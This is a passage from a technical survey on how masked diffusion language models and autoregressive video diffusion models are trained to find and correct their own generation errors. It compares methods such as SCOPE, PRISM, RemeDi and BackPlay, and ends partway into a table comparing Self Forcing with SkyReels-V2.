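LLaDA's loss never rewarded copying visible tokens, so Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to the network not having been trained on its own errors. They also suggest that an error can become harder to correct over time, because the tokens generated after it are chosen to fit it and then make it look more likely. However, some of the 70.1% would occur even without a bias toward visible tokens. The test selects errors that the network made with confidence, and a network given almost the same text again will often make the same prediction.

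The strength of the bias varies between models and kinds of error. Jhingran (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, found that a small masked model gave visible tokens a probability of about 50% even when they were random. By contrast, *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) artificially altered tokens in 2,000 samples and found that a pretrained model gave them much lower probabilities than the correct tokens. Neither test used the model's own mistakes.

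### SCOPE and D3IM

Yu and colleagues address the bias with a sampler, D3IM, and a training method designed for it, SCOPE (Self-Conditioned On Prediction Errors). D3IM gives a token no credit for having been committed earlier:

1. The answer starts as a series of blanks.
2. The network predicts a token at every position, including those that already hold one.
3. The sampler ranks the predictions by confidence and keeps the top ones. The number it keeps rises evenly, so an answer of 256 tokens written in 64 passes gains four tokens per pass.
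4. Every other position becomes a blank, whatever it held before.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the last pass, in which the sampler keeps every prediction.

A committed token therefore stays only if the network predicts it again with enough confidence. Otherwise the sampler overwrites it or turns it back into a blank. The only exceptions are the markers that end a text, which the sampler never keeps before the last pass. Without this rule, a fifth of the answers in one test ended in their first half.

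SCOPE prepares the network for such partly wrong texts. Each training example goes through four steps:

1. The procedure masks a random share of a real text, on average half.
2. The network fills the blanks by sampling at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common. This raises the share of wrong tokens from about 5% to between 20% and 45%.
3. The procedure writes in the 30% of predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the other blanks empty.
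4. The network reads the result and predicts the original token at each drafted or blank position.

If $D$ is the set of drafted positions, $B$ the set of remaining blanks, and $r_i$ the probability that the network gives to the original token at position $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|D\cup B|}\sum_{i\in D\cup B}\log r_i .$$

Original tokens that were never masked do not count towards the loss. About half of the training steps skip the draft and use ordinary masked training, so the model stays good at filling blanks. The procedure takes 500 steps on educational web pages, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

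With 64 passes, the original LLaDA solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems under standard decoding. Switching to D3IM without training lowered this to 48.0%, while D3IM after SCOPE raised it to 68.3%. In one published example, the untrained model made 274 changes to a single answer, many of them switching a position between a word and a line break. Chen and colleagues saw similar oscillating edits in DMax's uniform-noise model. After SCOPE, the model's changes were more useful, such as replacing "hour" with "minute".

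A test on 200 of the problems shows that overwriting caused the harm. With the untrained model, D3IM solved 47.0% of them when it could both remask and overwrite tokens, and 63.0% when it could only remask. After SCOPE, the remask-only version solved 66.0% and the full sampler solved 70.5%. That difference is only nine problems, which is weak evidence that overwriting adds anything to remasking. The 32-problem difference with the untrained model is much stronger evidence that such a model should not overwrite its own tokens.

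### What produced the gain

Yu and colleagues retrained the model several times, changing one part of the recipe each time, and tested each version with D3IM on GSM8K.

| Training | GSM8K with D3IM |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| Blanks only, same data and number of steps | 46.2% |
| SCOPE, with the loss on every position | 57.5% |
| SCOPE, with randomly chosen predictions written in | 65.1% |
| Full SCOPE | 68.3% |

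The second row rules out extra training steps as the explanation, although SCOPE also runs the network an additional time in about half of its steps. The row does not show that the errors had to come from the model, because Yu and colleagues did not train a version on random errors. The closest substitute is XDLM, a version of LLaDA that other researchers trained on a mixture of blanks and uniform noise. With D3IM it solved 60.3%, which closes more than half of the gap between the untrained model and SCOPE. XDLM and SCOPE differ in more than the errors they were trained on, so the type of error may not explain the remaining eight points. Still, XDLM's score suggests that training on random errors removes much of the obstacle.

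A matched experiment in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* supports the same conclusion. After 2,000 steps of training with uniform noise, LLaDA-8B gave the wrong token the lowest probability in 61% of damaged programs, compared with 15% after the same training on blanks alone. However, the errors were swaps that the researchers chose, not tokens that LLaDA had written with confidence.

D3IM's score depended little on how SCOPE draws its draft tokens. It was 66.0% when SCOPE always took the most likely token, and 66.8%, 68.3% and 68.7% when it sampled at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Under standard decoding the effect was larger, with the score rising from 42.2% with the most likely tokens to 55.2% at a temperature of 2.0.

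### The gain depends on the decoding rule

SCOPE gives almost no benefit when the trained model uses any other sampler. Each cell below shows the score before and after SCOPE, with 64 passes. The Tolerator sampler drafts an answer, then refines it in a separate phase.

| Benchmark | Standard, no revision | D3IM | ReMDM, guided by confidence | ReMDM, with a capped remasking rate | Tolerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
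| HumanEval | 14.0% → 6.7% | 5.5% → 29.3% | 9.8% → 6.1% | 6.7% → 5.5% | 21.3% → 21.3% |
| GSM8K | 55.3% → 52.8% | 48.0% → 68.3% | 54.8% → 52.5% | 52.1% → 47.8% | 65.4% → 65.7% |
| MATH-500 | 18.8% → 19.2% | 17.8% → 23.6% | 16.2% → 14.2% | 14.6% → 14.4% | 19.6% → 17.2% |

Yu and colleagues explain that SCOPE teaches the network to replace a wrong token directly, a skill ReMDM never uses because it always blanks a token before replacing it. This explains the lack of improvement but not the losses. Under standard decoding, the trained model solved 11 of the 164 HumanEval problems instead of 23. ProSeCo's training on drafts improved LLaDA even when it generated text without corrections, but that training was far longer than SCOPE's and used mostly mathematics and code instead of web pages. Training on a model's own errors therefore doesn't automatically improve ordinary generation.

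The table also shows that a better sampler can raise scores without training. Tolerator brought the original LLaDA to 65.4% on GSM8K, within three points of SCOPE with D3IM. The original model's weak scores at 64 passes leave a lot of room for improvement. On MBPP, SCOPE with D3IM scored 30.8% at 64 passes, compared with 20.4% for standard decoding of the original model, but at 256 passes it scored 36.6%, compared with 39.2%. On GSM8K, SCOPE with D3IM continued to improve with more passes, reaching 73.8% at 256. All of these scores come from single training runs of one model.

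### Models that change correct tokens

Models trained only on uniform noise are prone to the opposite failure, overwriting correct tokens. *Know When to Hold 'Em* (Nafez and Henderson, 2026) studied three such models, DUO, UDLM and SEDD, each with 169 million parameters. Each model generated a 512-token text in the usual way and then revised it in 20 greedy passes, in which every position takes the network's first choice. The twentieth pass still changed between 173 and 270 positions. Because the network makes these changes independently, they conflict, and the texts became repetitive.

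Nafez and Henderson measured keeping and correcting separately by replacing between 10% and 40% of the tokens in real texts with random ones and running a single pass. Correct-token retention is the share of undamaged positions where the network's first choice is the existing token. Averaged over six collections of text, DUO restored 45.2% of the damaged tokens and retained only 47.2% of the undamaged ones. A version of DUO trained on 26 times as much text did better at both, but the gap between the two rates shrank from 2.0 points to 1.1.

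A network can miss an answer that is in its input, which Nafez and Henderson trace to the training loss. When less than 40% of the text is noise, a wrong first choice at a damaged position adds between 13 and 100 nats more to the loss than a right one (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At an undamaged position, the same mistake adds between 0.09 and 1.32 nats.

The loss function suggests a further explanation. The loss is lowest when the network's output at each position equals $\pi$, the probability of each token given only the *rest* of the text. An ideal network's output would therefore not depend on the token already at that position, and it would be equally accurate at damaged and undamaged positions, which is nearly what the experiment found. The ordinary sampler takes the visible token into account through the formula for $\gamma$, the probability that a token is original. In the earlier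 worked example, this sampler would almost always keep the visible token under uniform noise, whereas a greedy pass skips this calculation and writes in the more likely alternative. If this explanation is right, much of the damage comes from using the network's output in a way it was not trained for.

Some changes do less damage but still don't help. *Sumi* (2026) tested a uniform diffusion model with up to seven times as many extra passes as it needed to write an answer. Between 58% and 100% of the revision steps overwrote a committed token, but mostly the model changed a token and later changed it back. At most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version, and accuracy stayed the same on every task.

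### A reward for keeping correct tokens

Nafez and Henderson add a term to the loss that directly rewards retention. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the noise left position $i$ unchanged and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the original token there. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}u_i\log p_i\right],$$

with $\lambda=0.02$. SEDD needs a slightly different version because its network outputs ratios of probabilities. The extra term uses predictions that the network has already made, so it adds almost no computation, and it leaves the sampler unchanged.

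The term raised retention by an average of 26.5 percentage points across the three models and six text collections, while accuracy on damaged tokens hardly changed. For DUO, retention rose from 47.2% to 77.4%. The number of positions changed per greedy pass settled between 3 and 11. Greedy passes now improved the text. Five of them lowered DUO's generative perplexity from 105.9 to 49.6, while its entropy stayed above that of real text. With ordinary sampling alone, the models had similar MAUVE scores with and without the term, as one would expect if ordinary sampling already protected correct tokens.

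With this reward, a model trained only on random errors can learn to leave correct text alone, which fixes one weakness of uniform noise. A comparison that tests such a model with a greedy sampler and without the reward may therefore understate what uniform noise can do. DMax's comparison may have this problem.

The experiment is weak evidence about plausible errors, because every wrong token in it was random. A reward for keeping visible tokens could make preservation bias worse. DUO kept 0.004% of the random tokens without the reward, 0.05% with it, and 0.22% when Nafez and Henderson raised $\lambda$ to 0.1. These rates are tiny, but a fluent mistake already has a much higher probability than a random token, so it would take a smaller reward to preserve it. The stronger reward also raised DUO's retention to 87.2%, but greedy passes then improved its text less.

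Training masked models to keep correct tokens has sometimes hurt their performance. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* added a loss on correct visible tokens to its training with uniform noise. After four rounds of remasking, the model trained with this loss repaired 18.2% of programs with one error, compared with 20.5% for the model trained without it. The sampler remasked only tokens with a probability of 0.9 or less, and the extra loss made the network more confident everywhere. In 53% of programs, compared with 44% without the extra loss, no token fell below the limit in the first round, so the sampler remasked nothing and the error remained. The difference in repairs is small and comes from one training run of each model. In SCOPE, extending the loss to every position lowered the GSM8K score by almost 11 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the many easy positions diluting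 the signal from the errors.

The right amount of reward therefore depends on the sampler. A greedy pass overwrites any token the network doesn't support, so the network must learn to support correct ones. A sampler that remasks only tokens with low confidence already keeps those with high confidence, and raising confidence further can make it leave errors in place.

### Random and plausible errors in the same test

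Jhingran tested both failures under both kinds of error. The task was to fill gaps in a passage whose visible text also contained mistakes. Jhingran fine-tuned copies of a 170-million-parameter masked model for 8,000 steps each, with different errors in the visible text:

- One copy saw no errors and learned only to fill blanks.
- Another saw uniform noise in about half of its texts, at rates of up to 15%, which averages 3.75% over all texts.
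- A third saw uniform noise at a fixed rate of 15% in the texts with gaps.
- The last copy saw a mixture at the same rates as the second copy. A quarter of its wrong tokens were uniform draws, a quarter followed the frequency of words in the data, a quarter were close in meaning or use to the original, and a quarter were the base model's own predictions.

The mixture is therefore only partly self-generated, and its predictions came from the model before fine-tuning, so they were not on-policy. For the tests, Jhingran replaced 10% of the visible text with either random tokens or plausible ones. GPT-2 chose the plausible tokens using only the text to their left, so none of the copies had trained on exactly this kind of error. Some tests remasked suspect tokens while the model filled the gaps, and others overwrote them once at the end. The table gives the results for plausible errors.

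| Errors in training | Method of repair | Errors found | Edits that hit an error | Correct tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remasking | 3.5% | 57% | 0.29% |
| Uniform noise | Overwriting at the end | 5.8% | 72% | 0.26% |
| Mixture | Overwriting at the end | 19.7% | 88% | 0.31% |
| Uniform noise | Remasking | 15.0% | 67% | 0.83% |
| Uniform noise, fixed 15% rate | Remasking | 27.2% | 63% | 1.82% |
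| Mixture | Remasking | 35.0% | 75% | 1.28% |

When the model overwrote tokens at the end, training on the mixture more than tripled the share of plausible errors it found, with almost no increase in damage to correct tokens. This supports the use of realistic errors, although the experiment doesn't show how much the model's own predictions contributed to the mixture. The amount of noise also mattered, since with remasking the higher rate of uniform noise closed more than half of the gap in errors found, but it also caused the most damage to correct text. With remasking, the copies trained on the mixture and on the lower rate of uniform noise each found 95.9% of random errors.

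Finding more of the plausible errors barely improved the filled gaps. Jhingran scored the filled gaps from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the original passage. When the visible text contained random errors, training on uniform noise and remasking raised the score by 3.8 points over the copy trained without errors. With plausible errors, the gain was 0.4 points, or 0.5 after training on the mixture, and neither gain was statistically significant.

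The errors did little damage to nearby predictions, so there was little to undo. In the copy trained without errors, accuracy was about 10% within two tokens of a random error and about 15% three or four tokens away. Plausible errors caused no such dip in any copy. This counts against the usual argument for self-generated errors, that fluent mistakes do more harm because they skew the predictions around them. Jhingran suggests that a replacement close to what the context predicts is hard to detect and does little harm because it changes the meaning only slightly.

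That suggestion fits many ordinary word choices, but not the errors most often used to argue for self-generated training. Changing "France" to "Japan" or "1440" to "4440" produces fluent text with a different meaning, and *Targeted Remasking* showed that the change to "Japan" steered a model firmly towards "Tokyo". Jhingran notes that the experiment did not cover swapped names and numbers. It was also limited to one small model, one training run per copy and 256 passages of web text per test.

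Programs are a stricter test, because one plausible but wrong token can make them fail. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* repeated its repair test with wrong tokens drawn from the base model's five most likely tokens at each position. After four rounds of revision, the model trained on uniform noise kept 72% of its repair advantage over the one trained on blanks. It kept only about half of its advantage in giving the wrong token the lowest probability. With either kind of training, almost none of the models' repairs to their own failed programs succeeded. Those programs typically differed from the reference solution by 59 tokens.

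## Training a detector to flag errors for regeneration

A masked diffusion model has already learned to fill blanks, so it could revise its text without learning to overwrite tokens if it could find the wrong ones and remask them. An ordinary model's confidence does not reliably indicate which tokens are wrong, so several groups have trained a detector, a small added network that scores every visible token for correctness. The sampler then remasks the lowest-scoring tokens. Schiff and colleagues instead train one network both to fill blanks and to write corrections.

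### What the detector learns

Let $b_i$ be 1 if the visible token at position $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_i$ be the detector's score, between 0 and 1. The loss is the binary cross-entropy

$$\ell_i=-\,b_i\log s_i-(1-b_i)\log(1-s_i).$$

If tokens in a given situation are correct 30% of the time, a score of 0.3 gives the lowest average loss. A well-trained detector's score therefore estimates the probability that a token is correct.

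A token is labeled correct only if it is identical to the token in the reference text. If the reference has "large" and the model wrote "big", the label is 0, however good the sentence is. This matters less for a detector than for an editor, which would learn to change "big" to "large". A false alarm from the detector uses some extra computation, but the generator can still write "big" again.

The main methods differ in where the wrong tokens come from. RemeDi (Huang, Wang et al., 2025, *Don't Settle Too Early*) starts with random tokens. PRISM (Kim, Kim et al., 2025, *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*) uses the model's own guesses. BackPlay (Liu et al.) also uses the model's guesses, but takes them from a much earlier stage of generation.

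| Method | Wrong tokens in training | Positions in the detector's loss | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemeDi | Random tokens, then the model's own outputs | All | Detector and whole generator |
| PRISM | Guesses made from nearly the same text | Filled positions only | Detector and generator (on LLaDA, through a small set of added weights) |
| BackPlay | Guesses made from a much emptier text | All visible positions | Detector only |

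### RemeDi: random tokens first

RemeDi's first training stage masks a share $t$ of the text and replaces a share $0.4\,t(1-t)$ of the remaining tokens with random ones. At $t=0.5$, a 100-token text has 50 blanks, 5 wrong tokens and 45 correct ones. There are always fewer wrong tokens than blanks, so a pass that fills every blank and remasks every wrong token would still end with fewer blanks than it started with.

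The detector also scores blank positions, where it is trained to predict the probability that the network gives to the true token. In each pass, the sampler ranks all positions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones and sets the rest to blank. The number it keeps rises steadily from pass to pass.

Liu and colleagues describe RemeDi's errors as uniform noise, but this is true only of this first stage. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for good final answers. The model generates these answers from blanks, so its training includes its own mistakes, although no labels mark which tokens were wrong.

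Huang and colleagues compared the first stage with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and settings.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either kind | 80.3% | 34.7% | 41.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 40.1% | 48.2% | 43.4% |
| RemeDi, first stage | 83.6% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 44.0% |

RemeDi came out ahead on all four tests, but the margins are small. It led by three problems on HumanEval and 13 on MATH-500, and either lead could be due to chance.

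With a much larger training set, RemeDi reached 86.3% on GSM8K after the first stage and 89.1% after the second. Reinforcement learning also raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of human preference, from 12.5% to 24.8%, but lowered its score on the science test GPQA from 32.6% to 29.5%. Reinforcement learning can improve a model in many ways, so these gains are weak evidence that training a model on its own errors helps. After 200 steps, RemeDi and LLaDOU, a similar reinforcement-learning method, differed by one point on GSM8K.

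### PRISM and its guarantee

PRISM masks part of a real text and fills one or more of the blanks with tokens sampled from the model. The detector then scores the filled positions. Kim and colleagues prove that, with one filled token per example, the ideal score is

$$s_i=P(x_i=y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the original token, $y_i$ is the guess and $y_{-i}$ is the rest of the text. This is the quantity $\pi$ from the earlier discussion of the ideal editor, the probability of a visible token given everything around it.

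The proof begins by blanking position $i$, which recovers the masked text from which the model made its guess. The model's input did not include the original token, so the guess adds no information about that token beyond what the masked text provides. The guess therefore matches the original with probability $\pi$, and the binary loss is lowest when the score equals that probability.

One could also calculate $\pi$ by masking each token in turn and rerunning the network, but this takes one run per token. PRISM's detector scores all the tokens in the same run that fills the blanks.

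The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a detector flexible enough to represent the answer. The choice of position and the guess may depend on the masked text, but not on the original token. The proof does not require the guess to come from a good generator, or even from a model, so a uniform draw from the vocabulary would lead to the same ideal score.

Unlike PRISM's loss, those of RemeDi and BackPlay also cover tokens that the procedure left unchanged. Their ideal score is the probability that a visible token is the original, which depends on how errors arise. The token in the earlier worked example has a probability of 0.01 in its context, and PRISM's ideal score for it is 0.01 for any source of errors. If the loss also covers unchanged tokens and 10% of positions hold replacements, the ideal score is 0.9998 under uniform noise and about 0.32 under draft errors.

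Because data is limited in practice, random tokens would give the detector few examples of the mistakes it has to catch. Kim and colleagues expect the model's own guesses to help because these resemble the tokens that appear in generation. They did not test random replacements, but in one experiment the detector improved when the guesses were more varied and included some less likely tokens.

The guarantee weakens when the procedure fills several blanks at once, as it did in all the main experiments. The ideal score becomes an average over the sets of positions the procedure might have filled. Suppose it always fills both words of "New York" or "Los Angeles" together. Each guess is then independent of the true city, so every word gets a score of one half, and "New York" and "New Angeles" get the same scores. If it fills only one word, the other is still the true one, and "Angeles" after "New"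 gets a score of zero. Kim and colleagues found that filling fewer tokens at a time gave better text for the same total number of training guesses.

### What PRISM achieved

Kim and colleagues added PRISM to LLaDA-8B-Instruct using about 100,000 programming examples. They compared it with ReMDM, which remasks tokens at random, on the same fine-tuned network. The table gives the share of problems solved with 256, 512 and 1,024 passes.

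| Sampler | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 25.6% / 34.1% / 36.6% | 18.2% / 27.8% / 31.9% |
| ReMDM | 26.2% / 34.8% / 42.5% | 19.7% / 28.5% / 32.9% |
| PRISM | 28.0% / 39.0% / 42.7% | 21.8% / 29.1% / 32.3% |

PRISM outperformed the other methods with 256 and 512 passes. With 1,024, random remasking did just as well, presumably because a sampler with that many passes has enough left to refill the correct tokens it remasks. On free text from a 170-million-parameter model, PRISM scored 0.278 on MAUVE with 128 passes, compared with 0.057 for ReMDM.

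The detector also worked with a generator it had not been trained alongside. When it chose the tokens to remask for the original LLaDA, LLaDA's HumanEval score rose from 23.2% to 34.1%. This fits the theory, since the score an ideal detector assigns depends on the data and not on the generator.

PRISM repaired 19 of the 26 syntax errors in the programs LLaDA wrote for HumanEval, such as an "elif" with no condition. It could not repair a program that read a string of musical notes one character at a time when some notes were two characters long. The program's overall approach was wrong, although each token fit its neighbours. PRISM also rewrote a correct program into one that failed when a list became empty.

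A low score can also mean that many words would fit. In "I ___ to school", "school" may score low because it is one of many possible destinations. Kim and colleagues tried training the network to predict the whole distribution at each visible position, which lets the sampler allow for this uncertainty. This method took about twice as much training to match the simple score. Allowing for uncertainty then raised the MAUVE score at 256 passes from 0.359 to 0.433, close to the simple detector's 0.419.

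### BackPlay: old guesses in a newer text

PRISM's guesses come from a text that is almost the same as the one the detector reads. During generation, however, a token may date from a stage when most of the answer was blank, and only the later text may show that it is wrong. BackPlay's "look-back" construction recreates this situation:

1. The procedure masks part of a clean text. This is the later stage of generation.
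2. It masks more of the same text to create an earlier stage.
3. The frozen generator fills the blanks in the earlier text.
4. The procedure finds the positions that are blank in the earlier text but visible in the later one, and selects those where the generator was most confident.
5. It writes the generator's guesses into these positions of the later text. All other visible tokens stay correct.
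6. The detector scores every visible token in the result, with exact agreement with the clean text as the label.

In a text of 1,024 tokens, for example, the later stage might have 256 blanks and the earlier one 768. The generator then guesses from 256 visible tokens, and its guesses could go in any of 512 positions. With the settings for LLaDA, the procedure inserts 16 guesses, and the detector judges them with more than 700 correct tokens visible. Choosing confident guesses makes the errors harder to spot, and also means many of the 16 are correct.

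During generation, the sampler runs the detector every four passes. It remasks at most two tokens, and only if their scores are below 0.25. It also skips the few positions it remasked most recently, because the generator might otherwise keep writing the same token there.

### Random against self-generated errors

Liu and colleagues trained a second detector with uniform draws instead of the generator's guesses. They kept the generator, the detector's design, the rest of the training recipe and the sampler the same. They also tested a sampler that remasks at random. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the average number of passes for samplers that fill one to five tokens per pass.

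| Method | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 75.4% / 160 | 70.3% / 78 | 61.3% / 52 | 56.2% / 40 | 47.7% / 37 |
| Random remasking | 75.8% / 338 | 72.0% / 156 | 66.6% / 75 | 63.1% / 59 | 51.1% / 41 |
| Detector trained on uniform noise | 75.7% / 158 | 70.7% / 79 | 63.6% / 53 | 58.4% / 41 | 49.4% / 36 |
| BackPlay | 76.7% / 246 | 74.3% / 109 | 70.8% / 66 | 67.5% / 50 | 59.5% / 40 |

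At four tokens per pass, BackPlay leads the detector trained on uniform noise by nine points, far more than chance would explain. Among the detector results, this one best isolates the effect of the source of the errors, and it comes close to the controlled test that the comparisons between editors lacked. The detectors still train on different numbers of errors, because a random token is almost always wrong while a model's confident guess is often right. But BackPlay's detector has fewer errors to learn from, so this difference is unlikely to explain its lead.

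The pass counts complicate the comparison. Generation with the detector trained on uniform noise took about as many passes as generation without remasking, which suggests that the detector rarely flagged anything. The formula for the ideal score predicts this, since a detector trained on uniform noise gives plausible tokens scores near 1, and almost none fall below the limit of 0.25. A higher limit might have made this detector more useful, but Liu and colleagues used the same limit for both.

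When the two detectors use similar numbers of passes, the lead from training on self-generated errors shrinks from nine points on GSM8K to between one and four. At about 50 passes, BackPlay solved 67.5% of the problems and the detector trained on uniform noise solved 63.6%. At about 40, the scores were 59.5% and 58.4%. On MBPP, BackPlay reached 33.8% with 36 passes, while the uniform-noise detector needed 44 for the same score.

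BackPlay does not compare its look-back construction with using guesses made one step earlier, as in PRISM. It also does not evaluate PRISM or RemeDi under matched conditions, and the published scores come from different training data and samplers. It is therefore unknown whether older guesses are more useful as training errors than recent ones.

### Freezing the generator

Training the detector and the generator together could damage the generator's ability to write, and it also changes the errors while the detector is learning to detect them. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, comparing two versions that used the same look-back errors and sampler.

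| Training | Without remasking | With remasking |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only, frozen generator | 61.33% | 63.46% |
| Detector and generator together | 60.56% | 62.62% |

Joint training lowered the score by 0.8 points in each column, or about ten of the 1,319 problems, a difference that chance could easily produce in a single training run. The stronger argument for freezing is practical, since a company that has already tested a model can add a detector without changing what the model writes when remasking is off. PRISM limits the damage differently, by keeping the ordinary loss for filling blanks in its training.

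### Remasking as an alternative to retraining

LLaDA2.1 has no separate detector, but its editor assigns a probability to every visible token. Because the editor was trained on random tokens, it may be bad at choosing replacements for plausible mistakes. *Targeted Remasking* proposes using the editor only to find errors, then masking those tokens so the model can fill in the blanks, which it is well trained to do. This token-to-mask method needs no additional training and uses the low-probability rule from the previous section.

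Yao tested the method on LLaDA2.1-mini in two papers, with very different results. Each cell gives the score with overwriting, then with remasking.

| Benchmark | *Targeted Remasking* | *Remask, Don't Replace* |
|---|---|---|
| CMATH | 82.33% → 88.25% | 92.26% → 92.35% |
| HumanEval+ | 64.00% → 61.00% | 76.83% → 80.49% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.72% → 21.72% | 43.94% → 45.96% |
| PIQA | 82.37% → 81.94% | 80.90% → 82.64% |
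| IFEval | 73.01% → 74.12% | 83.36% → 84.47% |

The large gain on CMATH in *Targeted Remasking* came mostly from correcting answers whose reasoning was right but whose final number was garbled, such as 188 for 18. These made up 155 of the original model's 194 errors. Remasking repaired 92 of them but introduced 39 new errors of various kinds. Yao chose the settings by trying 108 remasking configurations on 100 problems from the same test, which favours the method slightly.

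In *Remask, Don't Replace*, the gain on CMATH nearly disappears because the unmodified model already scores 92.26%. It makes only 85 errors, so most of the garbled answers must have disappeared without remasking. Both papers used the same weights and main decoding thresholds, but the second used different software to run the model. The software, the prompts or the method of extracting answers probably caused many of the original errors. The first paper's GPQA-Diamond score of 21.72% also suggests this, since guessing among four options would average 25%.

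The same low baseline also weakens the evidence for retraining. In Yao's tests, Self-Generated T2T raised the CMATH score from 82.33% to 87.80%. Remasking without training did slightly better, at 88.25%, and the unmodified model in the better set-up beat both. So neither gain on CMATH is good evidence of how much its method would help a properly configured model.

*Remask, Don't Replace* tests remasking more fairly. Yao used one configuration, chosen on GSM8K, for 17 benchmarks. Scores rose on 15 of them, usually by less than two points, and the model needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain on GSM8K, because neither stricter thresholds for filling nor more aggressive overwriting reached the same accuracy.

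Yao also tried the method on RemeDi's released model. Remasking by the network's plain probability solved 87.0% of GSM8K problems in about half the passes that RemeDi's own detector took to solve 86.3%. The rule for filling blanks also changed, so the change of detector may not account for the saving. Overwriting the tokens that RemeDi's detector flagged lowered the score to 67.0%. RemeDi's training taught the network to predict tokens only at blanks, so it had no practice replacing visible ones.

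Remasking therefore removes much of the need to train a model to *replace* its own errors, but the model must still learn to *find* them, because an editor trained on uniform noise tends to give plausible mistakes a high probability. BackPlay's comparison suggests that training on self-generated errors helps with this. *Targeted Remasking* itself recommends further training on errors recorded from the model's own generation, and Yao regards the two approaches as complementary. However, Yao tested the retrained editor only with overwriting, so how much retraining adds when the sampler remasks has not been measured.

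## The same choice in video, image and continuous diffusion

A text model can remask a suspect token, but a video model that streams its output cannot take back a frame that viewers have already seen and can only stop the fault from spreading. An autoregressive video diffusion model generates a video in chunks of a few frames, denoising each chunk from Gaussian noise with the earlier chunks, called the history, as context. In the usual training method, teacher forcing, the history comes from a real video. During generation it consists of the model's own frames, so each new chunk inherits their faults and adds more. Within seconds, the video often becomes oversaturated and loses its texture, which *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls drift.

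Engineers can prepare a video model for errors in earlier frames by adding Gaussian noise to real frames or by training it on its own generated frames. Gaussian noise has much the same strengths and weaknesses here as uniform noise has in text.

### Noise on the history

Diffusion Forcing, a 2024 method by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, gives each frame its own random noise level during training, so the model learns to continue from earlier frames with any amount of noise. SkyReels-V2, a video model trained this way, also adds noise to its own earlier frames while it generates. This helps because the noise hides fine detail, which contains most of the errors that arise within a single frame, according to *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

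The noise also hides correct detail. *Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model without a clean reference produces less consistent video. It also points out that the noise is still added to real frames, so the mismatch between training and generation remains.

Gaussian noise moves each value up or down at random, whereas oversaturation moves many values in the same direction. Wang and colleagues measured how systematic the errors from a drifted history are. They gave a model the same noisy frame twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one, and compared its predicted velocities (the direction and speed in which the network moves a noisy frame towards a clean one). Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two velocities. The systematic share of the error, over many draws of the noise, is

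$$\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\rVert^2+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

The measured value was between 0.89 and 0.99 on three models. A network that takes the history as input could therefore learn to predict most of the error and cancel it. The measurement varies the noise but keeps the history fixed, so it does not show that all videos drift alike.

### Self Forcing and the missing target

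Self Forcing, a 2025 method by Xun Huang and colleagues, goes furthest in training the model on its own output. During training, the model generates a whole video, basing each new frame on the frames it has already generated.

This removes the real frames from the history, but it leaves the model without a correct target to train on. Suppose a dog runs left in the real video but sits down in the generated one. The real next frame shows the dog running, so it no longer follows from the history. Liu and colleagues explain that the ordinary denoising loss would need the correct next frame for each history the model generates, and no dataset contains those frames. The text methods have the same problem, but a generated video can differ from the original in many more ways.

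Self Forcing therefore compares distributions instead of frames. Its distribution-matching loss uses scores, where a score is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy video more probable. If $G_\theta$ is the generator and $x_t$ is a noised copy of a video it has made, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(s_{\text{data}}(x_t)-s_{\text{gen}}(x_t)\bigr)\frac{dG_\theta}{d\theta}\right].$$

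A large pretrained teacher supplies $s_{\text{data}}$, and a second network trained on the generator's output supplies $s_{\text{gen}}$. The two scores cancel once the generated videos follow the teacher's distribution. No single video has to match a real one, so the sitting dog is acceptable if sitting is plausible.

The drawback is that this approach needs a teacher, which has 14 billion parameters for a student of 1.3 billion. The teacher also denoises all frames together, so its output for earlier frames depends on later ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that this makes the student worse at modeling cause and effect. In a video generated by LongLive, another model with such a teacher, the level of milk in a glass rises and then falls while the milk is still being poured.

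### Drift beyond the training length

Self Forcing learned from five-second videos, and Liu and colleagues report severe error accumulation when it generates longer ones. Guo and colleagues scored the visual quality of 15-second videos in five-second segments. Self Forcing's score fell from 67.1 in the first segment to 66.2 in the second and 63.0 in the third. The score for LongLive, which generates longer videos during training, rose from 66.6 to 67.2. This suggests that Self Forcing drifts because its training rollouts are short, although the two models also differ in other ways.

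Video quality also depends on which frames the model can use as it generates. Liu and colleagues' own method, Rolling Forcing, denoises several neighbouring chunks together, so that the model can use each to correct the others before committing any of them. It also keeps the first frames of the video as context throughout. Its imaging quality changed by 0.01 points over 30 seconds, compared with 4.63 points without the first frames as context, even though the model still trained on its own history.

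Three papers have measured drift in both Self Forcing and SkyReels-V2, which was trained on noised real histories. Both models start from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base, Wan2.1.

| Evaluation | Measure of drift (lower is better) | SkyReels-V2 | Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
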